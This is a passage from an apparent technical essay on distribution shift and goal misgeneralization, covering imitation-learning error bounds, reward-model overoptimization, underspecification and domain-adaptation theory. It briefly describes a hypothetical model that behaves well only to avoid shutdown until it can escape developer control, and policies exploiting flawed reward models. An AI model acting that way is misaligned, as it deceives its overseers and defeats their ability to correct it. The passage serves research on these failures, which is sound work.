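With ε = 0.0003 and T = 100, the learner would average 0.03 mistakes per task if its error rate stayed what it was on the expert's states. The bound allows 3, a hundred times as many.

This bound is the best possible without further assumptions, because a learner could make all its errors on the first step, with probability Tε, and then incur the maximum loss on every step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the items can take only two values, a mistake can flip every later answer until another mistake flips them back. With a 1 percent error rate when the previous item is correct, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of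 100, compared with 1 if the error rate stayed constant.

One remedy is to train the learner on the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process.

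Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε on the states the learner itself reaches, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Let the learner act for the first few steps and the expert finish the task. Giving the learner one more step adds at most u times its chance of disagreeing at that step, so giving it all T steps adds at most uTε. If u is 2, the extra loss in the example above falls from 3 to at most 0.06.

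For this to work, the expert must be available throughout training and must know what to do in situations that an expert would never get into. An imperfect policy must act, in reality or in a good simulator, for a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. Some available policy must also fit all the collected states well. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the bound is T²ε again.

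DAgger deals only with shifts that the learner causes within its training environment. It would not have helped the agent in the coin game, because the coin was at the right-hand end of the original levels no matter how the agent moved around them.

Later work has shown that quadratic growth in lost performance is avoidable in some settings and too optimistic an estimate in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a learner more the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's actions. The analysis treats each demonstration as a whole. For an expert that never acts at random, it limits the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task. A departure lowers performance by at most T, so the bound on lost performance grows only in proportion to T. This result requires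 the learner's set of policies to include the expert's and the learner to use the same parameters at every step. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. The T²ε result still holds when only the average error per step is known.

The problem can be much worse for robots, whose actions vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different physical systems, each with its own expert, so the learner cannot determine which system it is in. Any smooth, non-random policy that imitates the expert well makes one of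 the two systems unstable. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

Language models face a version of the same problem because each word they generate becomes part of their next input. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst case for a student model trained only on its teacher's writing, L²ε for a text of L tokens. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect on a simple task where a model looks up numbers and keeps a running total. They edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The larger the share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected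 by earlier mistakes.

These are mostly failures of competence, and the last result suggests that better models can overcome some of them. They matter here because they stop a guarantee from applying to deployment even when the outside world has not changed.

### Optimizing a learned reward

Developers often cannot write down a reward, so they train a *reward model* to predict human judgments and then train a policy to score well on it. The reward model has its own training distribution and in-distribution guarantee, but training the policy changes which outputs the reward model has to judge.

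*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, shows that a reward model with a low expected error on its training distribution D of state-action pairs can still produce a policy with high regret. Errors are scaled from 0 to 1. If some policy has a regret of at least L, and the pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D, then some reward model has an expected error below ε on D even though that policy is optimal for it.

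The proof constructs a reward model that equals the true reward except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, where it assigns the highest true reward of any pair. It errs by at most 1 on a set with probability below ε, so its expected error is below ε. Under this model, the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so no policy can do better.

A small enough expected error does rule this out if D covers every pair. If the expected error is ε and the rarest pair has probability d, the error on any pair is at most ε/d, and a policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most 2ε/d per step. But if d is one in a million, this bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 per step only when the expected error is at most 0.00000005. A language model can write so many different responses that most of them have probabilities far below one in a million.

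Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express the danger in terms of coverage, an averaged relative of the weight ratio. Take a base language model and a better policy that one would like to match. The coverage number κ is the average, over the better policy's responses, of how many times likelier that policy is to give a response than the base model is. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. For any method of choosing a response, and any κ from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there are a true reward, a reward model and a better policy for which the method's regret is at least

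¼ · √(κ · ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and κ = 1,600, that is 0.1, ten times the typical error of the reward model.

Best-of-N sampling illustrates the mechanism. The base model generates N responses, and the one that the reward model scores highest is returned. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the base model's responses is worthless but gets the top score. Best-of-N sampling then returns a worthless response 63 percent of the time with N = 1,000, and more than 99 percent of the time with N = 5,000. The reward model has not changed, and its average error on the base model's responses is still small.

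Huang and colleagues saw this pattern on a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy first improved and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They also give a method that limits how far the choice can stray from the base model and keeps regret within a constant factor of the lower bound, however large N becomes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an older experiment in which an Atari agent trained from scratch on a fixed reward model. The predicted score rose during training while the true score collapsed.

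Updating the reward model as the policy changes can help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains it, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chat, although reweighting cannot supply judgments of outputs missing from the data.

A policy that exploits a bad reward model is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the feedback the policy learned from was wrong. But the feedback used to train the reward model may have been entirely correct. The reward model met its guarantee on D and then failed on the distribution created by optimizing the policy.

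### When average performance is enough

A developer could accept that D′ will differ from D and keep training. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues for this in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that only average behavior over a long time is important. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but developers train it on the new cases and it adapts before the losses become serious. They don't need to anticipate the situations in which two goals would lead to different behavior, because those situations enter the training data when they occur.

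Christiano states the aim as a bound. Let m be the most that one decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming that the AI behaves well afterward. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the model has learned from a given case. Over T decisions, the total shortfall compared with an aligned model should be at most a constant times

m · k · √T.

The shortfall is the sum of the losses from each decision. Standard results on continual learning show that, when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), this sum grows at most in proportion to √T, where T is the number of decisions. If the constant is 1, m is $10 and k is 100, a million decisions lose at most $1 million, an average of $1 each. Over 100 million decisions, the average is at most 10 cents.

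This is a serious answer to the coin experiment, because an agent that kept learning in levels with displaced coins would miss many of them at first, lose some points and probably learn to collect them. Christiano acknowledges that neural networks do not have convex losses, so he expects a similar bound for them on heuristic grounds but does not prove one. He also assumes an objective that correctly measures the value of each decision, and he notes that people who cannot understand what an AI is doing might let a situation deteriorate through thousands of small steps. He treats the low-stakes case as one half of the alignment problem and the handling of catastrophes as the other half.

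Tree Gridworld shows how much the stakes matter. In both versions, the agent kept training on its own experience. When trees could return, even at a rate of one in a million, it eventually learned to protect them, and the bad period would look small when averaged over a long enough time. When trees could not return, further training was useless. Cutting down the last tree forfeits all future reward, so m is enormous and the bound offers no reassurance. Similarly, if one payment could lose $10 million instead of $10, the same calculation would allow an average loss of $1 million per decision.

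The same problem arises when mistakes grow with the square root of the number of decisions, T. A learner that makes √T mistakes makes 1,000 in a million decisions. Its error rate is only 0.1 percent and still falling, but even one irreparable mistake among the 1,000 would be unacceptable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual aim in continual learning, an average regret that shrinks to zero, implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. They therefore require the *total* chance of catastrophe to approach zero.

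Trial and error alone cannot achieve that. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate why with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which from its experience, and it cannot undo the choice once it finds out. It needs another source of information, such as a supervisor it can ask for help. Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they compare an agent's performance only with what was still possible in the states it reached. By that standard, an agent that has chosen the bad action performs perfectly from then on. Christiano's bound avoids this mistake because m includes the lasting effects of a decision.

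A capable model with the wrong goal might also behave well until the stakes are high. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that knows its developers will shut it down if it acts badly, so it acts as intended until it can escape their control. It would behave differently from a model with the intended goal only when it had a high-stakes opportunity like this. Retraining on millions of ordinary decisions would therefore never penalize its goal, and the first case that revealed the goal might come too late.

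Plaut argues that designers cannot avoid these problems by training on every possible situation. That is infeasible in a sufficiently general setting, and new situations keep arising that were impossible at the time of training. A model also cannot always work out the right response to something new. If a robot learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter, its training data don't determine whether it should treat a vase as precious, worthless or irrelevant. Constant human supervision would catch some errors, but it becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and people may react too slowly.

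This is a convincing argument that D′ will differ from D in general settings. It is weaker for narrow ones, such as a classifier that checks the outputs of one unchanging model for a stable group of users. It also does not show that the differences will make a proxy diverge from the intended goal, since many changes are harmless under either goal. Nor does it refute the low-stakes reply, which already assumes that shifts will happen. The robot can break one cheap vase, be corrected and be more careful with the next, but a patient may die in a surgical robot's first unfamiliar case, before anyone can retrain it.

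## Which goal is learned when the training loss is equal

Whether a distribution shift causes harm depends on which policy training has produced. When several policies have equal training loss, the rest of the training process determines which one is learned, including the architecture, the order of the data, any earlier training and chance.

### Same pipeline, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline *underspecified* if it could return many different models with similar expected loss on the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently in deployment, because the pipeline may return a bad model even though it could have returned a good one with similar loss.

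D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate b and the number of days m a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate b − 1/m, so the first case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both b = 0.3 with m = 10 and b = 0.7 with m = 2. At the peak, about 30 percent of the population is infected with the first pair of values and about 5 percent with the second. When they fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of m.

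Underspecification differs from having training data that make the wrong feature useful for prediction. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, so the most accurate classifier for such photographs has to use the ink, and any well-trained model would have the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, however, models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently. Researchers can therefore look for underspecification by retraining with new seeds and stress testing the resulting models, which means testing them on inputs chosen to reveal differences that ordinary test cases miss.

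For one such test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was at most weakly related to its accuracy on pixelated ones. A much larger classifier trained on far more data was more accurate on both, but the standard deviation across its copies was still 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

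Recognizing pixelated objects is a skill rather than a goal. An experiment with language models is closer to goal misgeneralization because it tests for a specific proxy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

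On 9,815 new examples from the same source, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, so held-out guarantees for the best and worst copies would differ by only about one point. McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence doesn't imply the second, but a model that had learned to check only whether the first contains every word of the second would judge that it does. The copies' accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

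A copy that scores zero behaves exactly as the word-matching rule predicts. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so even the best copy had not really learned the intended rule. The seed determined how heavily a copy relied on the proxy, but every copy relied on it to some degree.

Later work suggests that the copies fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the loss landscape, which assigns a training loss to every possible setting of a network's weights. The copies that did relatively well on the misleading pairs lie in one basin of this landscape, and the copies that matched words lie in another. Moving gradually between the basins means passing through settings with a higher loss, so ordinary training is unlikely to carry a model across once it has settled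 in one. The scores in the two basins are also too similar for training to favor a move.

### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralized behavior in their video-game agents across several random seeds, so chance can't be the whole explanation. They think inductive bias mostly determines whether goal misgeneralization occurs, and they give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal.

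When a proxy and the intended goal give equal training loss, a network may learn the proxy for two reasons. First, the proxy may use simpler features, or features that the network picks up more readily. To run right, an agent has to distinguish one direction from another, while to collect a coin it has to recognize the coin and find a way there. Second, the proxy may offer denser reward. The coin gives reward once, at the end of a successful episode, but an agent that values moving right can make progress at every step.

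Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but people care more about food and love, which provide much more frequent feedback. They also cite work by Singh and colleagues showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better at the true objective when it trains on a proxy reward. An agent may therefore come to pursue a proxy because doing so is an effective way to learn the training task. These explanations are plausible, but the game experiments didn't vary simplicity or density separately, so they can't show how much each matters.

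*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) provides better evidence that networks learn shortcuts differently from exceptions. Kumar took trained classifiers whose training data mostly followed a misleading pattern and applied a fixed disturbance to every training input. The disturbance changed the classifiers' answers far more often on inputs that broke the pattern than on those that followed it. Kumar's explanation is that the networks handle the typical inputs with one shared rule and fit the exceptions one at a time.

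This matters when training contains a few distinguishing situations, because a model can get them all right by memorizing them and still apply the proxy to new ones. By the end of training, the loss no longer separated these situations from the rest, but the disturbance did. Kumar used it to find the exceptions and give them more weight in further training. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent. The method reached 85.8 percent when it had access to the true groups.

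### Predicting the goal from the training history

The most systematic study of which goals agents learn is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, which Jason Brown and Edward Young published in May 2026. Their agents navigated randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes, seeing only the pixels. In each stage of training, an agent earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Brown and Young trained 298 agents using 190 training pipelines.

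For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Four colors and six shapes give 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. One color and two of the shapes had never served as goals. The training reward did not determine whether an agent should choose, say, a red ring or a blue cross.

The agents might have behaved erratically, but their choices were mostly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

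1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The 24 scores therefore summarize most of what an agent does across 276 unfamiliar situations. This supports describing the agents as having goals, at least in the behavioral sense.

Among the 108 agents trained without distractors, shape usually influenced later choices more than color did, but the balance depended on the particular features. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature. The stronger influence of shape is not a general rule even in mazes,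 because Langosco and colleagues' maze agent usually followed color, although it too learned from pixels with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

Agents also continued to value the features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the training stages could change the result considerably.

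To explain these effects, Brown and Young built a model called *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent by ten numbers, w, although the real network has 4.8 million parameters. Let φ list an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for each it lacks. The value of the object to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table, the same for all agents, of how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). Training on a goal changes w until v reaches a fixed target.

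Only the total value has to reach the target, so training leaves the split between features open. If the target is 1, an agent could value red at 1 and crosses at 0, or the reverse, and earn the same reward in mazes where the only object is a red cross. The split depends on S and on the value of w when the stage begins. Suppose that the network learns all features equally readily, doesn't confuse them and starts with every value at zero. Each stage then divides whatever value is still missing equally between the goal's color and its shape:

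| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then blue ring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red ring starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only the missing 0.5, split equally between red and the ring shape. The ring shape therefore gains 0.25, half of what it gains in the last row. The agent still values crosses at 0.5, so it would prefer a red cross, worth 1.25, to a red ring, worth 1, even though the ring was its most recent goal.

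The real network learns some features more readily than others. With Brown and Young's estimates of S, and again starting from zero, training on a red cross assigns about two-thirds of the value to the shape, while training on a red diamond assigns only about 44 percent. The red diamond result matches the preference for red in the agent trained on red diamonds.

The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices. On pipelines left out of the fitting, its error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a model that treats all outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that included both goals but not their order had an error of 0.155, almost as low as the full model's. Order can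 have a large effect in particular cases, but it explains little of the overall variation.

In 87.7 percent of pairs, the model fitted to all the data correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The figure was 79 percent on a measure that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young also fitted a model only to agents with one training stage, and it predicted the behavior of agents with two stages much better than chance.

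These results show that the choice among equally rewarded goals can follow regular patterns, but they are far from enough to predict the goals of a large commercial model. The study used one network design, one learning algorithm and at most two training stages. It trained each agent with only one random seed, so it can't separate the effect of a pipeline from random variation between runs, which mattered a great deal for the BERT copies. Fitting the study's model also took about 82,000 observations of how agents behaved in unfamiliar mazes. A developer could not have obtained S from the training data and the loss alone.

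### Simple in which representation?

Networks often generalize well even when they could have memorized their training data. One explanation is that training tends to find simple functions. If so, this tendency might also favor the intended goal over a proxy. The tendency could explain why nobody expects a cat classifier to reverse its answers when one pixel changes color, and why a network would be more likely to learn "green" than "grue".

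Some evidence links simplicity with the right kind of generalization. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that a larger learning rate makes networks both easier to compress and less dependent on misleading features. The learning rate can therefore affect which features a network relies on, even when the data are the same.

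The proxy is often simpler than the intended goal. For example, matching words is simpler than working out who did what to whom. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, note that shortcut features tend to overshadow the more complex features that determine the answer. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2021) studies cases where the intended feature predicts every training label perfectly and the shortcut doesn't, such as telling cows that usually stand on grass from camels that usually stand on sand. Classifiers still fail when the backgrounds change, even though the animal's shape was enough to label every training example correctly.

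How simple a rule is also depends on the representation, as with "green" and "grue". "Black cross" and "red cross" are about equally simple in English, but Brown and Young's agents learned much less about black than about red. The dish game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is clearer evidence. Removing the extra copies of the dish's position from the input made the mouse much less inclined to seek the dish, although the two goals stayed the same.

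No single bias is right for every task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that a classifier should rely on shape to recognize a bird in an unusual setting, but that color or texture may be the better guide for traffic signs and medical images. A bias toward shape could therefore hurt on those tasks. Designers have to know which features the task calls for, and the training data may not contain that information.

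Teney and colleagues look for alternative solutions by training several models on the same data and penalizing them for responding to the same changes in the input, which pushes each model toward different features. This uncovers useful features that ordinary training ignores, and some of the models do better after a distribution shift. But all of them fit the training data, so someone still has to choose between them using data from another distribution or knowledge of the task.

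A bias toward simplicity is a reason for hope when the intended goal is simple in the terms the network uses. Nobody has a reliable way to check in advance whether a goal like "be honest" is simple in those terms. A rule such as "say what the listener will believe" may be simpler for a network that already predicts what people will think.

### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on their training distribution usually do better on other distributions too, which is a more practical reason for optimism. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks. They tested each one on new cases from its training distribution and on cases from a shifted distribution. After a standard rescaling, plotting one accuracy against the other often gave an almost perfectly straight line.

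The line explained 99.6 percent of the variation in accuracy after the shift for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested on a newly collected version. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4 percent. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it. Accuracy could still be much lower after the shift, but the models that did better in training also did better after it.

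Miller and colleagues also found shifts where models with equal accuracy in training had very different accuracy in deployment, so underspecification can still matter. In Camelyon17, models detect tumors in tissue images and are tested on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95 percent accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new one. The variation remained even after averaging ten training runs of each model.

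The BERT copies are another exception because they all had about the same accuracy in training. A line through thousands of models, from poor to excellent, can fit very well even if it can't rank a group of equally good ones. Choosing between an intended policy and a proxy policy with the same loss requires ranking models within such a group.

Recent work suggests that the usual tests make accuracy on the line, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, look more reliable than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a misleading feature. Accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions, but most of the leading test sets they examined still show it, which suggests that these sets don't change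 the harmful correlations. A good result on such a set therefore provides little evidence about how a model will behave when a proxy no longer matches the intended goal.

Averages can also hide the problem within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for large groups of cases on which models with higher accuracy in training did worse. One test set consisted of 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system that was not in the training data. The correlation between models' accuracy in training and their accuracy on these X-rays was 0.86 across the full set, but −0.60 across a selected 55,000 of them (77 percent).

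The researchers chose the cases with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, because someone who searches long enough might find a subset with any desired correlation. The correlation stayed negative when the two groups had entirely different kinds of architecture, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and selecting the most difficult cases brought it close to zero but did not reverse it.

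The share of a test set that shows a negative correlation varies widely. The largest group with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of the test set when models had to classify online comments as toxic or harmless, but only 6 percent in PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognize sketches. The published version of the paper therefore concludes only that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging.

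Sanyal and colleagues identify one way a model's accuracy can rise in training but fall after a distribution shift. If some training labels are wrong, the model can use irrelevant features to fit them, and those features then cause errors after the shift. They prove that, for linear classifiers, the error after a shift must be large under certain conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features.

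Accuracy on the line is therefore good evidence about shifts that resemble those where researchers have observed it, such as a new collection of similar photographs, but much weaker evidence about shifts that separate features which went together in training. Methods designed to predict performance after a shift have the same weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the groups in a test set differ by a feature that is strongly but misleadingly correlated with the label. When the groups differed only by the category of object, the same kind of method worked reasonably well.

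## Guarantees that assume a link between training and deployment

Even a strong correlation across past test sets doesn't guarantee anything about the next shift. A theorem can extend a bound from D to D′ only if it assumes something about how the two distributions are related. Theorists have proposed several such assumptions. The important questions for each are whether it still holds when a proxy diverges from the intended goal, and whether a developer could find that out before deployment.

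The assumptions are easier to compare in a simplified version of the coin game, where a classifier predicts from a still image whether the agent has reached the coin. The intended rule classifies an image as positive when the agent is touching the coin, while the proxy rule does so when the agent is at the right-hand end of the level.

| Touching the coin | At the right-hand end | Share of training stills | Share of deployment stills |
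|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| No | No | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.45 |

The two rules agree on every training still but disagree on 90 percent of deployment stills, and the proxy rule is wrong on all of those.

### Training error, discrepancy and λ

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound that most later work starts from. For every model h in a set H,

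R_D′(h) ≤ R_D(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D, D′) + λ.

R_D(h) is the expected loss in training, here an error rate. The next term, ½ d_HΔH, is half the HΔH discrepancy. It is the largest change, between D and D′, in the rate at which any two models in H disagree, and it lies between 0 and 1. The term λ is the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single model in H achieves. If λ is small, at least one model in H does well on both distributions.

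To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. Whenever h errs on a deployment case, either h* errs too or the two models disagree, so R_D′(h) is at most R_D′(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under D′. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under D by at most ½ d_HΔH. Under D, they disagree only when at least one of them errs, which happens at a rate of at most R_D(h) + R_D(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because R_D(h*) + R_D′(h*) = λ.

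Now let H consist of the intended rule and the proxy rule. Both have zero training error, and λ is zero because the intended rule is never wrong. The rules always agree in training but disagree on 90 percent of deployment stills, so ½ d_HΔH is 0.9. The bound on deployment error is therefore 0.9 for both rules, although the actual error is 0.9 for the proxy rule and zero for the intended one. A developer cannot use the bound to tell which rule training has produced. If the rules disagreed on all deployment stills, the bound would be 1, which every classifier satisfies.

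Changing H doesn't help. Adding models can't reduce the discrepancy. Restricting H to the proxy rule makes the discrepancy zero but raises λ to 0.9. Restricting H to the intended rule makes both terms zero, but then the designers have already excluded the proxy by some other means.

Developers can estimate the discrepancy from unlabeled inputs, which is the bound's main practical attraction. They train a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the best classifier of a suitable form has an average accuracy of a on the two groups, the estimate of ½ d_HΔH is 2a − 1. In the example, a classifier that labels a still as deployment whenever the two rules disagree on it is right about every training still and 90 percent of deployment stills, so a is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.9.

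The estimate needs a lot of data, though. For a set H with a VC dimension of 10, the allowance for sampling error at 95 percent confidence is about 0.57 with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, and still 0.07 with a million. Finding the best second classifier is also computationally intractable for most reasonable choices of H, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. Developers therefore have to use an approximate search, which underestimates the shift if it misses the best classifier.

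Estimating λ generally requires labels from deployment. A large discrepancy also doesn't prove danger. Aaronson and colleagues object that the discrepancy can reach its maximum when a single irrelevant pixel changes color, because some pair of rules in H treats that pixel differently. They think it is almost never realistic to assume a small discrepancy in the cases people care about.

### Hedging or refusing

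More recent versions of the bound use a discrepancy specific to the trained model h instead of one over every pair in H. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) describes a discrepancy that holds h fixed and compares it with every other model in H. In the coin example, this discrepancy is still 0.9 for both rules because each is compared with the other.

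Stavropoulos proposes a new measure, the *shift multiaccuracy error*, that developers can minimize directly because it requires only labeled training data and unlabeled deployment inputs. To compute it for h, developers take each rule f in H and subtract f's training error from the rate at which h disagrees with f in deployment. The largest result is the shift multiaccuracy error of h, and the deployment error of h is at most this number plus λ.

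Both coin rules have zero training error, so the measure penalizes disagreement with either of them. A classifier that follows one rule scores 0.9. The classifier with the best score, 0.45, follows neither rule. It gives the agreed answer when the two rules agree and guesses at random when they don't. No classifier can have a better worst-case guarantee from the same information, because any answer on a still where the rules disagree is wrong by one of them.

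In another approach, *testable learning with distribution shift*, an algorithm receives labeled training cases and unlabeled deployment inputs, then either returns a classifier with a guarantee or rejects the task. It must return a classifier when the two input distributions are the same. In the coin example, a sound algorithm with a small error tolerance has to reject the task nearly every time, because no single classifier could satisfy the guarantee under both possible labelings.

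A refusal would be much better than an undetected failure. But the guarantee still contains λ, so it doesn't protect against a change in the correct answers that leaves the inputs looking the same. The computation is also very demanding. For linear classifiers whose d input features follow a bell-shaped distribution in training, the known method's running time grows roughly as d^(1/ε²), where ε is the tolerance, so ε = 0.1 gives an exponent on the order of 100. Stavropoulos proves that, for the new version of the problem and a broad family of algorithms, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

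### Both parts of the link are necessary

Neither a small discrepancy nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success in deployment, whatever method the learner uses. The impossibility theorem described earlier shows this for a small λ. Ben David and colleagues proved a companion result for the case where the discrepancy is as small as one likes but λ has no limit. Both theorems hold even under *covariate shift*, the common assumption that the correct answer for each input, or the probability of each answer, is the same in training and deployment.

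The proof of the companion result uses the interleaved points on a line from the earlier example. Each deployment point lies between two training points, so simple rules can barely separate the two groups and the discrepancy is tiny. No point belongs to both groups, so the covariate shift assumption holds however the deployment points are labeled. The learner again can't determine which labeling is true, so the same error of at least 1/2 follows.

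A small discrepancy and a small λ together are enough for learning to succeed, and assuming covariate shift cannot replace either one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes the related point that making two sets of inputs look alike doesn't create labels where the training data had none. A developer without deployment labels can't measure λ, so they have to rely on their judgment about the task to decide whether it is small.

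Ben-David and colleagues also examined reweighting, which gives more weight to the training cases that most resemble deployment. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is yes below 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes above 0.9. Each available rule outputs yes below some threshold and no above it. Ordinary training produces a threshold of 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of inputs.

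If every deployment input lies above 0.9, that rule always answers no. Reweighting counts only the training cases above 0.9 and produces a rule that always answers yes. This cuts the error rate from 100 percent to zero if yes is still correct there, but raises it from zero to 100 percent if the correct answer has changed to no. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it can't tell from the data whether to reweight.

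A popular alternative is to train a network to use internal features that have the same distribution in training and deployment. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, showed with a counterexample that such features and a low training error don't guarantee a low deployment error. In the coin example, the agent is at the right-hand end in half of the stills in both settings, so the proxy, the agent's position, fully meets this criterion. A network that keeps only that feature has zero training error but gets 90 percent of deployment stills wrong.

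### Matching only the features that matter

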